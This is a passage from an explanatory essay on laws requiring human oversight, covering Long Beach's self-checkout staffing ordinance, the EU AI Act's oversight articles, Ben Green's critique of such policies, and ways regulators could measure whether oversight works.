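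The city's official reason for the ordinance was theft, but before the council voted, Modica (2025) told members in *Grocery Store and Drug Retail Establishment Staffing Requirements Item Follow Up* that Long Beach had no data showing a rise in theft at self-checkouts. Police figures for shoplifting in general had already fallen, from 819 cases in early 2024 to 753 in the same period of 2025. A further fall after the ordinance would therefore be weak evidence that it had worked.

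Modica, the city manager, also estimated that enforcing the law could require the city to add three to five employees and cost it $500,000 to $1 million. City staff preferred to let customers and employees sue, and the council agreed. The law firm Ogletree says a court can award $100 per employee on the first day, rising by $100 each day until the shop fixes the problem, up to $1,000 per employee per day. A shop with 100 employees could owe $10,000 for the first day and $100,000 a day from the tenth.

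Many shops switched off their self-checkouts. Days after the ordinance took effect in September 2025, the owner of Vons told KABC that four of its Long Beach supermarkets could not operate theirs. Donegan (2026), in *Monday Morning Coffee*, describes an August 2026 city memo that drew on a survey of managers and company representatives for 13 affected shops. Ten had closed their self-checkouts completely, and the other three had restricted them.

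The shops complained that the rules were complicated. They said it was hard to apply the 15-item limit to individually counted fruit and vegetables, and that the ban on locked-up goods meant staff had to step in more often. They also reported longer queues and worried about lawsuits, and some said they were now more cautious about opening new shops in the city. Labour groups told the city that the ordinance had lightened their members' workload, improved service and made shops safer. Some shops agreed that the ordinance had put more staff around the checkouts.

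The ratio alone may have made the machines unattractive. In the earlier example, where six self-checkouts served 2.25 customers a minute and a cashier served one, three self-checkouts would serve about 1.1. An attendant limited to three machines would serve hardly more people than a cashier, and the shop would still have to pay for the machines and the goods that go missing. But the shops faced several new rules and large penalties at once, so we cannot tell which made them close their machines. Chains that oppose similar laws elsewhere also have a reason to show that this one is costly.

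The ten shops that closed their self-checkouts no longer need anyone to supervise the machines. The closures may well reduce theft and give cashiers their old work back, which could be what the union wanted, but they don't show that an attendant supervises three machines better than six. The survey collected opinions and did not measure theft or queues.

Nate Rose of the California Grocers Association doubted that extra attendants would reduce theft, because most retailers discourage staff from stepping in. His point about confrontation is fair, but attendants can also help customers fix honest mistakes, and friendly attention seems to deter some thieves.

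### Other American proposals

The nearby cities of Costa Mesa and Santa Ana followed Long Beach in 2026. Rosenquist and Stilley's *From Long Beach to Providence* describes the two cities' ordinances as virtually identical, with the same ratio of one employee to three machines. However, Costa Mesa's own summary, *Self-Checkout Ordinance*, lists no such ratio. According to the summary, a shop must have one staffed till and a sign saying that self-checkout is for about 15 items. The shop has 15 days to fix a problem before anyone can sue, and the council will review the ordinance in 2027.

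California's legislature has considered similar rules twice. A 2024 bill would have required one employee for every two self-checkouts, but it failed in the Assembly. Its successor, Senate Bill 442, dropped the ratio and would require only that a staffed till be open, according to Modica's 2025 memo. LegiScan's *Grocery retail store and retail drug establishment employees* (2025) shows that an Assembly committee postponed the bill's hearing that August, and the bill was still pending when Rhode Island's passed.

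Rosenquist and Stilley also list proposals pending in mid-2026 in Anaheim, Massachusetts, New York City and Ohio. Bills in Connecticut and Washington State had failed when their legislatures adjourned. The Oregon proposal that Hamermesh opposed never reached the ballot. In October, a member of San Francisco's governing board proposed requiring one cashier for every three machines (Hughes, 2026, *SF supe proposes ordinance to tie number of self-checkouts…*).

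### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or helps decide who gets public benefits, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts. A camera that only looks for unscanned goods would not normally count, so the Act does not require a supermarket to have attendants. Software that monitors and evaluates the attendants' performance is listed as high-risk.

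Article 14 is mainly about design. The provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
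- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, although the law allows exceptions for policing and border control. Two people can still make the same mistake, especially if both have seen the system's answer.

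Article 26 covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. A deployer that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

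The two articles cover much of what an overseer needs to have real authority, including the power to stop the system and the knowledge to decide when, but they don't specify how much time the overseer must have. A deployer could give a well-trained reviewer a case every ten seconds and argue that it had met the competence requirement, though a regulator might reply that oversight at that pace is neither effective nor properly supported. The Act's treatment of automation bias is also weak, because people who know about a bias may still have it.

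None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, in The National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

The Act also requires the European Commission to publish guidelines on applying Article 14. Meanwhile, organisations can use older guidance on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts important decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The person must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. A clerk who approves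 every decision without reading it would not meet these requirements, but they don't explain how a regulator would detect this.

### Ben Green's criticism

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies from various governments and found three approaches. Some policies restrict fully automated decisions, some emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

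Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. People follow an algorithm's bad advice, reject its good advice and often can't tell the two apart. An agency can meet the first kind of rule by adding a person who does very little. Giving that person more discretion helps only if they use it well, and explanations of the algorithm's output do not reliably improve their judgement.

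The second objection is that a human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. If the decision turns out badly, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame that official, who becomes a "moral crumple zone". A rule meant to protect the public may therefore lead a government to use an algorithm it would otherwise have rejected.

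In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The court required that judges receive written warnings about the tool's limits and barred them from treating the score as decisive. It trusted judges to use the scores sensibly, but did not require evidence that they could recognise a wrong one.

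Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm before using it, by showing that it suits the decision and providing evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The AI Act requires a small part of this. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights and describe their oversight measures before first using it, but they don't have to show that the measures work or consult the public.

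Green gives stronger evidence that the policies are weak than that human ability is limited. The study compared what policies require with research on how people use algorithms, but did not measure how many errors officials caught under each policy. People can do better in jobs designed around their limits. Airport screeners, for example, catch most fake threats with the help of regular tests and retraining, but few people who review algorithmic decisions have similar support. Margondai and colleagues note that Melanie Fink has since applied Green's argument to Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective.

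### In defence of oversight duties

Defenders of human oversight reply that its success depends on the conditions. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs enough power over the system, suitable access to information about it, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, if a reviewer is tired and has no time, the job should be changed. Green could accept this and still ask why a government should use the system before anyone has shown that these conditions are met.

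Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides catching errors, a person may be there to take responsibility, to treat those affected with dignity or to slow a process down. Someone who has lost a benefit may want to explain their circumstances to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. But a person who is good at listening may be bad at finding errors, so lawmakers need to decide what they want the person to do. Crootof and colleagues criticise laws that add a human without considering this.

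Another argument for a legal duty is that organisations have little reason to pay for oversight when the errors harm somebody else. An agency that wrongly refuses someone a benefit may even save money. Applicants rarely know how carefully anyone checked their case, so they cannot put much pressure on the agency. This is a good reason to regulate oversight, but requiring a person to be present may not be enough.

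### Presence, workload, competence or performance

A law can require a person to be present, limit how much that person has to watch, require them to be competent, or require them to catch a minimum share of errors in a test. The table shows which of these each of the three main laws does.

| | Rhode Island | Long Beach | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Staffed tills, but not necessarily an attendant | A staffed till and attendants | People assigned to oversight |
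| Workload limit | No other duties while monitoring | Three self-checkouts per employee and no conflicting tasks | No number |
| Competence | No | No | Competence, training and authority |
| Tested performance | No | No | No test of the overseer |

A requirement that a human be present is the easiest kind to check. An inspector can count the open tills in a shop, or use transaction records to see which were in use on another day. Such a requirement is also the easiest to satisfy without improving oversight. A Rhode Island shop could open every required till and still leave one attendant with 12 self-service checkouts, and an office could seat someone at a screen to click "approve".

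An inspector can check a workload limit by counting the machines each attendant watches. In an office, the inspector can divide the hours reviewers worked by the number of decisions they approved to get the average time per decision. If two reviewers together approved 1,680 decisions in a seven-hour day, they spent an average of at most 30 seconds on each, even if the written procedure requires longer.

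However, the number of machines is a poor measure of workload. Three self-checkouts that each raise 24 alerts an hour take up as much of an attendant's time as six that each raise 12. An employer could keep to the limit and still overload staff by sending more customers to each machine. A limit on the number of AI agents per person would have the same weakness, because a company could give each agent more work. A limit on cases per hour would be harder to get round, although some cases take much longer than others.

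Competence is harder to inspect. Certificates and training records show that someone attended a course, but not what they can do now. An employer could satisfy a careless inspector with an hour of online training and a job description that gives reviewers the right to override the system. If managers then criticise everyone who uses that right, the reviewers have little authority in practice. An inspector could interview reviewers privately and look at what happened after they last overruled the system. Counting overrides is less useful, because a reviewer who never disagrees may be careless or may be checking a very accurate system.

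A rule on competence should also require people to keep their skills up, as the American rules for pilots and reactor operators do. Article 26 requires competence but sets no minimum amount of practice. A deployer could appoint someone who was expert in 2027 and let that person's skill fade for years before anyone noticed.

Testing comes closest to measuring whether oversight works. An inspector could plant errors in reviewers' ordinary work, as airports do, and compare the share the reviewers catch with a legal minimum. Margondai and colleagues recommend that regulators set standards like this for how often people detect errors, how often they intervene and whether they maintain their skills, instead of specifying how many staff an organisation needs. Each organisation could then decide whether to hire more people, slow the work down or improve the software.

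Employers could also manipulate tests by planting obvious errors, warning reviewers that a test is coming, or running it on a quiet day. The regulator would therefore have to set the timing itself and choose new cases for every test. It would also have to decide what share of the errors reviewers must catch, which is difficult when nobody has measured how well competent people do the job.

For many jobs, testing would cost more than it was worth. A city has little reason to plant unscanned items in supermarkets when a missed scan costs the shop so little. Testing makes more sense for decisions that can lead to someone losing a job or a home. If the aim is only to let customers deal with a cashier, as it partly was in Rhode Island, requiring a staffed till is enough.

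A performance standard may not protect the people doing the checking. The airport screeners who went without breaks performed as well as the rest but felt more distress. An employer could meet the standard by working its reviewers to exhaustion and replacing those who left, so a limit on workload may be worth having even if it doesn't help them catch more errors.
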